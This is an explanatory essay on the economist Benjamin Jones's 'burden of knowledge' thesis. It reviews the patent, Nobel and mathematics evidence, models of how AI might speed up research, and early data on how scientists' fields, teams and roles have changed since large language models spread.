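# Can AI overcome the burden of knowledge in scientific research?

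## What is the burden of knowledge, and does it slow innovation?

The burden of knowledge is the economist Benjamin Jones's term for the growing amount a person must learn before they can add something new to a field. Jones argues that as this amount grows, researchers train for longer, specialize more narrowly and depend more on teams, so the same research effort produces less. This is one of several explanations economists have offered for why productivity in rich countries did not grow any faster over the 20th century, even though far more people worked in research. Interest in the thesis has grown with large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and program. These models might ease the burden by supplying knowledge on request, but how much this would help research depends on whether Jones is right about the cause.

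Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the observation that nobody is born at the knowledge frontier, the most advanced knowledge in a field, and that this frontier keeps moving. Every innovator must first spend years learning to reach it. A factory can be handed to the next generation by transferring its title, but each new engineer has to learn what earlier engineers knew, at a limited rate and within one lifetime. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that innovators must first climb onto those shoulders, which takes longer as the frontier advances.

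### The circle of knowledge

Jones pictures all knowledge as a circle. One stretch of it might stand for electronics, another for biochemistry, another for economics. At any given time the knowledge at each point has a certain depth, D. A person who decides to become an innovator picks a place on the circle and a breadth, b, which is the share of the circle they will master. What they have to learn is breadth times depth, and the cost of learning it is

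E = (bD)^ε

where ε is a positive number that governs how steeply the cost climbs with the amount learned. Newcomers choose b but have to take D as they find it. If D doubles between one generation and the next, and the newcomers pay the same E as their predecessors, they can cover only half as much of the circle.

In the model, ideas arrive at random, and each takes a certain breadth of knowledge, k, to carry out. If k exceeds the inventor's own breadth, b, the inventor needs teammates to cover the rest, and the team size is k divided by b, rounded up. An idea that spans half the circle needs three people if each has mastered a fifth of the circle, and five if each has mastered only a tenth. Jones's real-world example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip, so the project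 needed Federico Faggin for that step.

In Jones's model, growth slows because people with narrow expertise have fewer facts and methods to combine into new ideas, a process called recombination. Friction between teammates is not a cause, because Jones assumes that putting a team together costs nothing.

Six predictions follow from the model. Over time, innovators will get more education, and if the depth of knowledge grows fast enough relative to the ease of learning, they will also specialize more and work in larger teams. At any given time, deeper fields should have narrower specialists and larger teams than shallow ones, but people in both should train for equally long. Training time is equal because people move into whichever field pays better until expected incomes level out, and in the model everyone spends the same fraction of their expected income on education. The same amount of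 training covers a smaller share of a deep field, so specialists there are narrower.

Longer training points to a growing burden of knowledge when expertise is also narrowing, because people who chose to learn a narrower field would have finished sooner if the frontier of knowledge had stood still. Longer training alone is not evidence of a growing burden, because in the model education rises even without one, as a larger economy makes inventions worth more.

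### Patents, prizes and age

Jones tested the predictions on the 2.9 million US patents issued between 1963 and 1999, which carry inventors' names from 1975 on. Patents do not give ages, so he wrote a program that searched a public website for inventors' birth dates and found about 55,000 of the inventors. Age at first patent, his stand-in for length of training, rose by 0.6 years per decade. Team size rose by 17% per decade, from 1.70 inventors per patent in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. To measure specialization, Jones counted how often people who invent alone switched category between one patent and the next. By this measure, specialization increased by 6% per decade.

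The differences between fields largely fit the model. Drug patents averaged 2.90 inventors and patents for amusement devices 1.41. Teams were larger on patents that built on more earlier patents, counting the ones they cite, the ones those cite, and so on. But in 30 of the 36 categories, from furniture to X-ray equipment, inventors were 29 on average at their first patent. In the published version of the paper, Jones (2009) still calls this similarity in age surprising.

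The age figures are the weakest evidence here. They cover only 7.5% of US inventors, all of whom had applied for at least one patent without assigning the rights to an employer or anyone else. Jones also kept only people who first appear in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, to make sure he was capturing their true first patents, but such a narrow range shrinks the measured differences between fields. He reports the same result for other age ranges. The findings on teams and specialization do not depend on the age sample and deserve more weight.

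Better evidence on age comes from *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008), which collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did the work that made them famous. The average rose by about six years over the 20th century, partly because the population was ageing. When Jones allowed for this, using the Americans in his data, he estimated that the typical start of an active career had moved from age 23 in 1900 to age 31 in 2000, with no rise in productivity later in life to compensate. After adjusting for field and country, he found an eight-year rise in the age of great achievement, and attributed about 60% of it to changes in productivity over the life cycle and 40% to the ageing population. People also finished their doctorates later, and differences in the age at which they finished typically predicted differences in the age of achievement. Scientists whose training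 was interrupted by the world wars had to make up the missing years afterwards, which suggests that the training was necessary for the work.

### What happens when the frontier jumps

These are all trends, and many other things also increased during the 20th century. Teams may have grown because communication got cheaper, because laboratories share expensive equipment, or because people who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements are now listed as authors. A sharper test would compare areas where knowledge grew suddenly with areas where it did not.

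Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found such a case in mathematics. Soviet mathematicians led the world in some subfields and lagged in others, and their government restricted them from travelling and publishing abroad. Around 1990, their results reached the West more or less at once. The working-paper version, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), compares the three subfields of theoretical mathematics where the Soviets had been strongest with the three where they had been weakest, using papers from 1970 to 2010 that had no Soviet authors. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 after in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest, and from 1.26 to 1.55 where they had been weakest. After controlling for subfield and year, the strongest subfields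 had an additional 8% increase in authors per paper.

The gap between the two groups had been stable for the twenty years before 1990, and cheaper communication or more expensive equipment is unlikely to have affected these subfields in particular at that time. Western authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also began to cite more Soviet work and publish on fewer topics, as Jones's mechanism requires. The effect is modest, about one additional author for every seven papers, and took about eight years to become statistically clear. We would expect a slow response if new cohorts adjust their training, but the delay also means that other influences could have contributed.

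Competition is one such influence. The economists Borjas and Doran had already studied the same event as an influx of rivals. They found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive, moved to lesser institutions or stopped publishing, and they saw no sign that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of mathematics. Scarcer jobs and journal space could also push people to collaborate. Agrawal and colleagues address this possibility by looking at Japan, which took in no notable number of Soviet mathematicians. Papers in Japanese journals show the same pattern, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to competition.

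If expertise is hard to acquire, researchers' work should have less impact when they move away from what they know. Ryan Hill and colleagues, Jones among them, reported this pattern across millions of papers and patents in *Nature* in 2025. They define a pivot as a move away from the topics and sources of a researcher's earlier work, and measure it by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the same author cited before. The further researchers pivot, the less impact their new work has, and this "pivot penalty" has grown over the past five decades. A rising burden of knowledge would produce that growth, but other causes could too. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, suggests the timing of rewards and changing journal preferences as alternative explanations. It also questions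 measuring distance by journals instead of fields, and finds the benefits of pivoting underexplored. Low citations may also partly reflect a newcomer's lack of reputation in the field.

The newest data fit the thesis less neatly. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles from six broad fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by about 37% and the topics of individual papers became slightly narrower, while the range of knowledge that papers cite held steady or widened a little. Jones would predict all of this. But when they reconstructed the publication histories of established researchers, they found no clear sign that individuals had narrowed. In Jones's model, teams grow because each member knows a smaller share of the field. If individuals have not narrowed, either projects now demand more breadth or some of the growth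 in teams has nothing to do with the burden. The measure may also be too coarse to detect narrowing, because it treats any two papers on the same topic as identical, and specialists can narrow a great deal within one topic. Researchers with greater depth, meaning more previous work in a paper's subfield, still drew more citations for it (about 8% more per standard deviation on the study's index), while breadth made little difference.

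### Burden or fishing out?

Even if the burden is real and growing, something else may account for most of the slowdown. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones (Charles, a different economist) and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, the progress achieved per unit of research effort, in a range of industries, products and firms, and found it falling sharply in nearly all of them. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That figure shows how much harder progress has become, but not why. Chip designers may have more to learn, or they may have made the easy improvements first, so that those left are harder to find however much one knows. Economists call this second explanation fishing out.

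The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, and Jones's own equation for long-run growth makes it plain why:

g = (1 − σ)n / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

Here n is population growth and σ reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. The parameter χ represents fishing out and is negative when past discoveries make the next ones harder. The term β(δ − 1/ε) represents the burden of knowledge, where δ is the rate at which depth grows with technology and β is the value of breadth to an innovator. Both are in the denominator and reduce growth in the same way.

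An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the burden of knowledge or fishing out is slowing growth. Suppose population grows by 1% a year and σ is zero. An economy with a burden term of 1 and no fishing out grows by 0.5% a year, and so does an economy with no burden and a χ of −1. If a technology made learning so easy that expertise no longer had to narrow, growth would double in the first economy and stay the same in the second. A tool that also searched for new ideas or ran experiments might offset fishing out too.

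The evidence that people train longer, specialize more and work in teams more often supports the existence of a burden, because fishing out alone gives them no reason to do so. This evidence doesn't show how much of the slowdown the burden causes, and Jones allows for both explanations. He comes closest to linking the burden to the slowdown with patents per US research worker, which fell by about half after 1975. He found no decisive trend in the time between an inventor's successive patents, and he considers the fall roughly consistent with the growth of teams. But if each inventor's name appears on patents as often as before, going from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors per patent lowers the number of patents per inventor by only about a quarter. That leaves a good part of the fall to be explained by fishing out, by growth in the number of researchers who do basic science and never patent, or by something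 else.

Researchers also dispute whether research has become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on an index from −1 to 1. A work scores high when later work cites it without also citing its predecessors. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell by over 90% in every broad field, though the absolute number of highly disruptive works stayed about constant. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, objected that any cited paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1, and that such entries are mostly database errors. They checked 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. When they excluded such entries, the decline in papers almost disappeared.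 *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980. Other critics point to citation inflation, because longer reference lists make a later paper more likely to cite both a work and its predecessors. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research, that a significant decline remains without the disputed entries, and that independent work adjusting for citation inflation also finds a decline. They are probably right that some decline remains, but it is much smaller. With a control for missing references, the index for papers falls by 0.08, whereas the original averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The index also can't distinguish the burden of knowledge from fishing out, in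 which the easy discoveries have already been made. Park and colleagues argue that fields are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same pace, but a data flaw common to all fields would also produce a uniform decline.

### When new theories replace old ones

A more basic objection to the thesis is that new knowledge can replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Astronomers before Copernicus had to master epicycles, the smaller circles that Ptolemy's Earth-centred system used to account for the apparent backward motion of the planets. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, later astronomers could skip most of this. Tools also reduce how much people need to learn. A programmer can write software without learning how to make a chip.

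Jones's model allows for this. He ties depth to technology through an exponent, δ, that can be positive or negative, so D may fall as technology advances, and he cites Thomas Kuhn's scientific revolutions as a way this could happen. But the record favours Jones's view that the burden grows. If replacement had outpaced accumulation, inventors should have become broader and teams smaller, but between 1975 and the 1990s inventors became more specialised and teams grew in nearly every technological category. Ptolemy is also an extreme case. Einstein superseded Newton, but physics students still begin with Newton because his mechanics remains an excellent approximation for most purposes. Whoever proposes a replacement also usually has to know the old theory well enough to show what is wrong with it, so the replacement mainly reduces what later generations have to learn.

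Committees that favour established people and safe projects could also produce older, narrower researchers in larger teams. If they are the cause, reforming institutions would do more good than helping researchers learn faster. This may well be partly true in universities, but it does not explain why teams grew under all seven types of patent ownership that Jones examined, including corporate and government ownership, or why mathematicians in particular subfields changed their habits after 1990.

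Jones saw two ways growth might escape the burden. New knowledge could help so much with further discoveries that it more than makes up for the effort of learning it. Or the burden could ease, either because a revolution simplifies a field or because people learn to pass knowledge on faster than it accumulates. He thought the speed of teaching probably had physiological limits, and the remedies he listed in 2005 were teachers' pay and curriculum design.

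## How could AI lighten the burden, and how much faster would research go?

Unlike better teaching, AI may reduce how much researchers have to learn, because they can consult a system with very wide knowledge. They may also need to recruit fewer specialists. Jones now argues this too, though he doubts AI will transform research as much as some AI companies expect.

### Looking further from home

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) compared research to walking down a corridor of doors, most of which open onto a broom closet and a few onto a palace. Opening a door takes effort, so researchers try the ones near what they already know, and the pivot penalty shows how badly their work tends to do when they move further away. A large language model is trained on text from nearly every field, and asking it a question takes little effort,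 so it can suggest combinations that no single specialist would think of. In terms of Jones's original model, AI increases each person's breadth, so fewer people can cover the same idea. He therefore expects research teams to shrink. However, suggestions from outside a researcher's own field are also the hardest for them to check.

In his April 2026 talk, Jones considered the most successful discovery tools to be specialized ones, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which predicts which crystals will be stable. Both search an enormous number of possibilities, but only within one field, so they help more with fishing out than with the burden of knowledge. Since the talk, general models have also produced major results in mathematics.

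*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) puts both kinds of help into one growth model. If the world's stock of knowledge is A ideas, each researcher has access to A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1, and looks for new ideas by combining those. If φ is a half, a researcher can use 10 out of 100 ideas, which make about a thousand combinations. When the stock grows to 400, the researcher can use 20, which make more than a million. The researcher's share of all knowledge has fallen from a tenth to a twentieth, which is the burden of knowledge, but there are now far more combinations than anyone could try, and nearly all of them are worthless.

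In this model, AI tools that find relevant papers raise φ, because φ includes knowledge a researcher can find when needed as well as what they already know. Other AI tools predict which combinations are worth testing, as the company Atomwise does for drug molecules. The two kinds of tool reinforce each other, since good predictions are more useful to a researcher with more knowledge to combine.

In a later paper, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. A team's productivity is the product of its productivity at each stage:

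ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α and β stand for questions and ideas, γ is the chance that a test succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. Because the terms multiply, better predictions can reduce the number of slow experiments needed. Suppose one molecule in 1,000 binds to a laboratory's target protein, and AI raises the hit rate to one in 10. The laboratory then finds 100 times as many molecules that bind, without running its tests any faster. This is probably the best reason to expect large gains even in experimental fields. However, the hit rate can't go above 100%, and a molecule that binds may still turn out to be toxic.

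People remain essential in this account because they judge which anomalies deserve an explanation, which explanations are plausible, and how much risk to accept in return for a more effective drug. Agrawal and colleagues assume that such judgment will stay hard for AI over roughly the next ten years, but the rapid progress they cite on the ARC puzzles makes that look doubtful. In these puzzles, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Leading models struggled to get past 9% in early 2024 and reached 87.5% by the end of that year. On a harder set released in 2025, scores rose from low single digits to 54% by January 2026, compared with 60% for an individual person. Puzzles are much easier to score than scientific judgment, so these results don't settle whether AI will still find such judgment hard in ten years.

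### What a filter throws away

An assistant that reads on a researcher's behalf also affects what the researcher never sees. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, build a growth model around this problem. AI first condenses the world's stock of knowledge, and people then make new ideas out of what remains, which they call refined knowledge. With too little of it people have nothing to combine, and with too much they are overwhelmed, so research productivity first rises and then falls as refined knowledge increases. The amount that reaches people is

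refined knowledge = stock of knowledge / level of AI

so at any given moment, better AI means that less gets through. Over the long run the stock also grows, and faster AI progress lets it grow faster.

Faster AI progress makes people more productive when they have far too much knowledge to take in, because it lightens their load. It also helps when they have very little, because the stock of knowledge grows enough to leave them with more. Mi and colleagues call the range in between an "AI trap". People there could still make good use of more knowledge, but faster AI progress leaves them with less, and research productivity falls. Mi and colleagues give the example of a groove pattern that engineers designed for space shuttle runways and others later used on highways to reduce skidding. A specialized tool for highway engineers might well have discarded the runway research as irrelevant.

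Even in the trap, faster AI still raises long-run growth, because the economy moves more people into research even though each researcher achieves less. The model also isn't based on data, and in its central formula AI acts only as a filter. A language model can do the opposite and bring in work from a field the researcher would never have searched, which is the effect Jones has in mind. The trap is therefore better taken as a warning about tools that only narrow down what people read than as a forecast for AI in general.

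### The slowest steps

Suppose that AI does give researchers better ideas. They still have to carry them out. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a research project as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, where "machines" includes telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. He then works out how much more progress the same budget would buy if AI improved. Three quantities determine the answer. The automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Machine productivity is how good they are at those tasks for the money. The third is the strength of bottlenecks, θ, which governs how far excellent work on one task can make up for poor work on another. If r is the output at each task, progress is proportional to

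(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most. If half the tasks have an output of 1 and the other half have infinite output, the ordinary average is infinite, but the harmonic mean is 2.

A project with θ = −1 behaves like a series of steps that people and machines do one after another. Making one step instantaneous saves only the time that step used to take. In Jones's main example, θ is −1 and machines account for a third of research spending, roughly the non-labour share in US and OECD statistics. The machine steps then also take a third of the time. If machines became infinitely good at what they do now, that third would vanish. The money spent on machines would pay for 50% more people, who would finish the remaining steps in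 two-thirds of the time those steps take now. Research would therefore take four-ninths of the original time (two-thirds of two-thirds), making it 2.25 times as fast. Most of this gain would come well before machines reach that limit. By Jones's formula, machines that are 100 times as productive would make research 2.04 times as fast.

Even a ceiling of 2.25 is too high, because much of the spending on "machines" pays for buildings, materials and laboratory instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the ceiling is 1.44. To raise the ceiling much further, AI has to take over work that people do now. The table gives the ceilings for infinitely good AI. Each ceiling is 1 divided by the square of the share of spending in the middle column.

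| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of original spending on all other tasks | Ceiling on the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All present machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All present machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| All present machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

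The step from 9 to 225 shows why Jones cares more about how many tasks AI can do than about how well it does them. But the last three rows also assume that every microscope, reagent and building becomes infinitely productive. If half of these inputs stay as they are, the ceiling of 4 falls to 2.25 and the ceiling of 225 falls to about 18, by the same arithmetic.

All this depends heavily on θ. With weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2), the ceiling rises from 2.25 to about 3.4, and it disappears as θ approaches zero. The main evidence for θ = −1 comes from Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who in 2019 estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But these estimates come from differences between people, not machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply to both, which is plausible, but a weak colleague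 may hold up a team in ways that a slow instrument does not.

Jones also appeals to history. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists do not seem to understand the economy vastly better as a result. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight by an even larger factor. These examples make strong bottlenecks believable, though in his talk Jones conceded that it is hard to say how to measure progress in economics. Because these machines all took over a narrow set of tasks, they are good evidence that speeding up a few tasks is not enough, but little evidence of how many tasks AI will eventually take over.

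A bigger gap, for the question of the burden, is that the model includes only a simple version of creative search, as Jones acknowledges. It treats choosing what to investigate as one more task, so better choices cannot make up for slow testing. In the four-stage model of Agrawal and colleagues, better choices can make up for it because a team with better candidates needs fewer tests. Wide knowledge is supposed to help by improving the choice of candidates. Jones's ceilings are therefore probably too low for fields where most effort goes into failed attempts, and more accurate where even a correct idea takes years to carry out.

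How much AI speeds up research will vary widely between fields. Jones accepts that a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking or is done on a computer. In drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiments, he thinks the gain could be modest even with superintelligence.

### From protein shapes to medicines

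AlphaFold is a clear example of how much the choice of goal matters. The system, from the AI company Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AI now does most of the work of determining protein shapes, at very large scale and low cost. But in developing a new cancer drug, finding the shape is one early step. Researchers also have to find the mutation that drives the cancer and learn how the protein behaves once the cell has chemically modified it. Then they need to find a compound that disrupts the protein strongly enough with few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. Jones expects AlphaFold to help with all this, but not to make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast.

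Laboratory hiring fits his view. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to validate and interpret its predictions. If those predictions had removed the main obstacle, one might have expected the laboratories to need fewer biologists.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about drugs. In 2025 remarks quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, he said that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the time to months or even weeks. He thinks AI suits problems that have too many combinations to try one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to learn from. Finding a molecule that binds to a protein fits that description much better than a clinical trial does, since a trial is run to produce data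 that nobody has yet. Hassabis and Jones may therefore disagree less than it seems, if Hassabis means the design of a drug and Jones means the whole path to a treatment. Hassabis also said in February 2026 that current systems could not yet invent their own hypotheses. He proposed testing for this ability by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

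In 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the much bolder prediction that biologists will make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years once powerful AI exists. Agrawal and colleagues compare this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.55% over ten years. Acemoglu left out changes to science itself because he considered large ones unlikely in that time. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, and that optimism helps them raise money.

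Amodei's forecast amounts to roughly a tenfold acceleration. In Jones's model, with θ at −1 and machines at a third of spending, even the most intelligent AI would have to take over at least about half of human researchers' tasks to make that possible. If AI took over 80% of those tasks, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. But if half of the equipment and materials stayed as they are, even infinitely good AI would need to take over nearly 80% of the tasks. In biology, those would have to include a lot of laboratory work.

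Amodei saw this difficulty himself. In the same essay, he proposed that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and work out which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. Jones quotes that passage at the start of his paper and tries to answer it. The two disagree mostly about what share of biology AI will be able to do, and the model takes that share as given.

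The US government's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, has the more modest goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

Smaller accelerations would still matter a great deal. Jones estimates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, a factor of about 1.44, people in 150 years would be around 50 times as well off as today, compared with about 15 times at the present rate.

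### Would the faster growth last?

That calculation assumes that growth stays at its higher rate for 150 years. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a single burst of AI progress will raise growth more at first than later. Suppose AI suddenly made research four times as fast, and each doubling of technology halved the growth produced by the same research effort. Growth would start at four times its old rate, fall to twice that rate after technology doubled once, and return to the old rate after it doubled again. Technology would still be more advanced than it would have been without AI, but it would no longer be improving faster than before. Jones thinks this fading is likely both for the economy as a whole and for Moore's law, given the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

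Steady automation of research would have a more lasting effect than a single burst. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, compares the two cases. If machines take over some research tasks once and then stop, long-run growth returns to its old rate. If they keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, growth stays higher because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With bottlenecks as strong as in Jones's example, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year does as much for research as increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year.

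The gains from AI may take a long time to appear. Agrawal and colleagues report a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Tonetti in which automation leaves output only 4% above its usual path after 20 years, and 19% after 40. The gains would come sooner if automation moved faster than Jones and Tonetti assume. If AI did every research task, people would no longer be a bottleneck. In the equations of Aghion and colleagues, growth then speeds up until output becomes infinite within a finite time.

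In the 2019 model of Agrawal and colleagues, AI raises growth permanently if it improves researchers' access to knowledge, but only for a time if it better predicts which combinations of existing knowledge will work. The second gain is temporary because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of possible combinations eventually overwhelms any tool. If population grows by 1% a year and nobody duplicates anyone else's research, raising φ, the model's measure of access to knowledge, from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%. Easing the burden of knowledge is therefore worth more in the long run than better prediction, provided that AI can keep φ at its higher level as knowledge accumulates.

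## What has changed in research since AI came into wide use?

If AI lightens the burden of knowledge, the trends Jones documented should slow or reverse. Researchers should find it easier to work outside their own fields, need fewer co-authors and make their first contributions sooner. Several groups have looked for such changes in papers published since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and large language models came into wide use. They found some, mostly small, but it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to them.

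### Moving into new fields

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed the publications of 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. They sorted the papers into 26 fields and found that scientists published in an average of 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025. The share of scientists who entered a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. The 2025 figures were about 16% and 23% above the levels projected from the 2011 to 2022 trend.

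Researchers' pivots, or shifts between fields, have also grown larger since 2022. Zheng and colleagues compared the mix of fields in each paper's references with the mix its author had cited over the previous three years, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average fell gradually from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, as one would expect if changing fields was getting harder, then rose to 0.242 by 2025.

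Established scientists pivoted further than before (0.256 in 2025, up from 0.223), but junior scientists pivoted about as far as they used to, even though their papers show more signs of AI-assisted writing. This is difficult to reconcile with the simplest version of Jones's argument, in which people who know the least should gain the most from knowledge on request. Zheng and colleagues suggest that established scientists have the money, contacts and freedom to change direction, while juniors need a recognizable specialty to win funding and promotion. If so, something other than a lack of knowledge is keeping juniors from changing direction.

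To see whether AI was involved, Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of each paper's wording resembled AI-assisted text. Authors with high scores worked across more fields than similar authors with low scores. The gap widened after 2022, but it existed before ChatGPT, so scientists who like to work across fields may have been quicker to adopt AI. Scientists also formed new habits of remote collaboration after the pandemic, during the same years, and some may have entered a new field because AI had become a popular topic there.

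The choice of scientists may also exaggerate the rise. The sample includes only people with at least three papers in the database between 2023 and 2025, and people who publish more tend to cover more fields. Zheng and colleagues report, though, that the rise remains when they control for the number of papers.

A scientist can publish in a field without knowing much about it. For example, a biologist may co-write an engineering paper with an engineer who writes the engineering half. Scientists' collaborators came from an average of 5.2 fields in 2025, compared with the 4.4 expected from the earlier trend, so some of the new breadth in scientists' publications may be due to ordinary teamwork.

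A less prominent result is therefore the most relevant to Jones's thesis. Among authors with high AI-writing scores, the breadth of their own papers depended less on the breadth of their collaborators, and this link weakened further after 2022. We would expect this if AI were supplying knowledge that used to come from colleagues, but the evidence is only suggestive because the link was weaker in this group from the start. The study also does not measure the quality of the papers in new fields. A better test would be whether the pivot penalty has shrunk.

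### Who does what in a team

Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied how teams divide their work, using the statements in which authors declare who did what. They grouped the roles declared in 117,211 multi-author papers, published in the journal PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025, into six activities, such as ideation, data and coding, and writing. They reasoned that a language model lets one person do a task that used to need several. For example, a researcher with a half-formed idea might once have asked one colleague about methods and another about a neighbouring literature, and can now ask a model about both.

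Participation fell below its earlier trend in five of the six activities. After adjusting for team size, field and authors' experience, Bianchini and Coroama found that the share of a team taking part in ideation was 2.6 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022. For a team of ten, this is about one fewer person in every four papers. The share taking part in writing fell by 2.7 points, after rising steadily before. Co-authors' roles also overlapped less. The average number of activities per author was almost the same in 2018–2019 (3.22) and 2024–2025 (3.21), but after adjustment it rose slightly up to 2022 and has fallen by 0.08 since.

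Nearly all the change came from new teams, meaning groups whose exact list of authors had not published together before. Established teams showed no clear break from their earlier trend. Bianchini and Coroama expected this, since people who have worked together for years have settled habits. But established teams wrote only about 15,000 of the papers, so a small change among them would also be harder to detect.

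The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. ChatGPT became available to every team at the same time, so nobody can check what teams would have done without it. Declared roles also record who took credit, which may change even if the work does not. Zheng and colleagues also found that roles narrowed, but about 94% of the papers they used for this came from PLOS journals, so their result does not independently confirm the study's.

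Narrower roles do not necessarily mean more of the specialization that Jones described, because a researcher's role can narrow while their knowledge stays the same. Suppose a statistician used to help write every paper because only she could explain the analysis. If the biologist on the team can now get that explanation from a language model, the statistician is listed only under data analysis. Her role has narrowed, but she knows as much as before, and the biologist understands more statistics. Bianchini and Coroama write that researchers may become able to do a wider range of tasks while actually doing a narrower one. The finding of narrower roles is therefore compatible with a lighter burden of knowledge, but it would also fit a team in which everyone knows less about the others' work.

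Jones expects AI to make teams smaller, but the evidence for that is limited so far. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated how much AI had modified the text of articles in PLOS and Nature journals. They matched papers with high estimates to papers with low estimates from the same journal and discipline whose first and last authors had similar records. In the PLOS journals, the papers with high estimates averaged 5.81 authors and those with low estimates averaged 6.07. The gap in the Nature journals was about the same size but not statistically significant.

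Teams with high scores were also about 0.6 years younger in both groups of journals, measured from each author's first publication. This is weak evidence that people now reach the frontier sooner, since younger researchers may just be more willing to let AI edit their prose. High scores can also reflect a paper's style or professional editing, and the study measures only writing, which is a small part of what co-authors do for each other.

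### What researchers report

Publication records can't show how scientists use AI before they publish. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research. If someone working 40 hours a week spent all seven hours on the same work, they could do about a fifth more of it. The scientists also reported more insight from other fields, the benefit most relevant to the burden of knowledge, but a survey can't show whether those insights led to results.

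Laboratory work did not keep up with the faster stages of research. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), 44% of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, to stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Jones's bottleneck model predicts this pattern. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, so the reported savings are probably higher than those of scientists in general.

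A larger 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Bianchini and Coroama, found that 84% of more than 2,400 researchers used AI tools. The most common routine uses were writing and coding assistance, and fewer researchers used AI for hypotheses or new methods.

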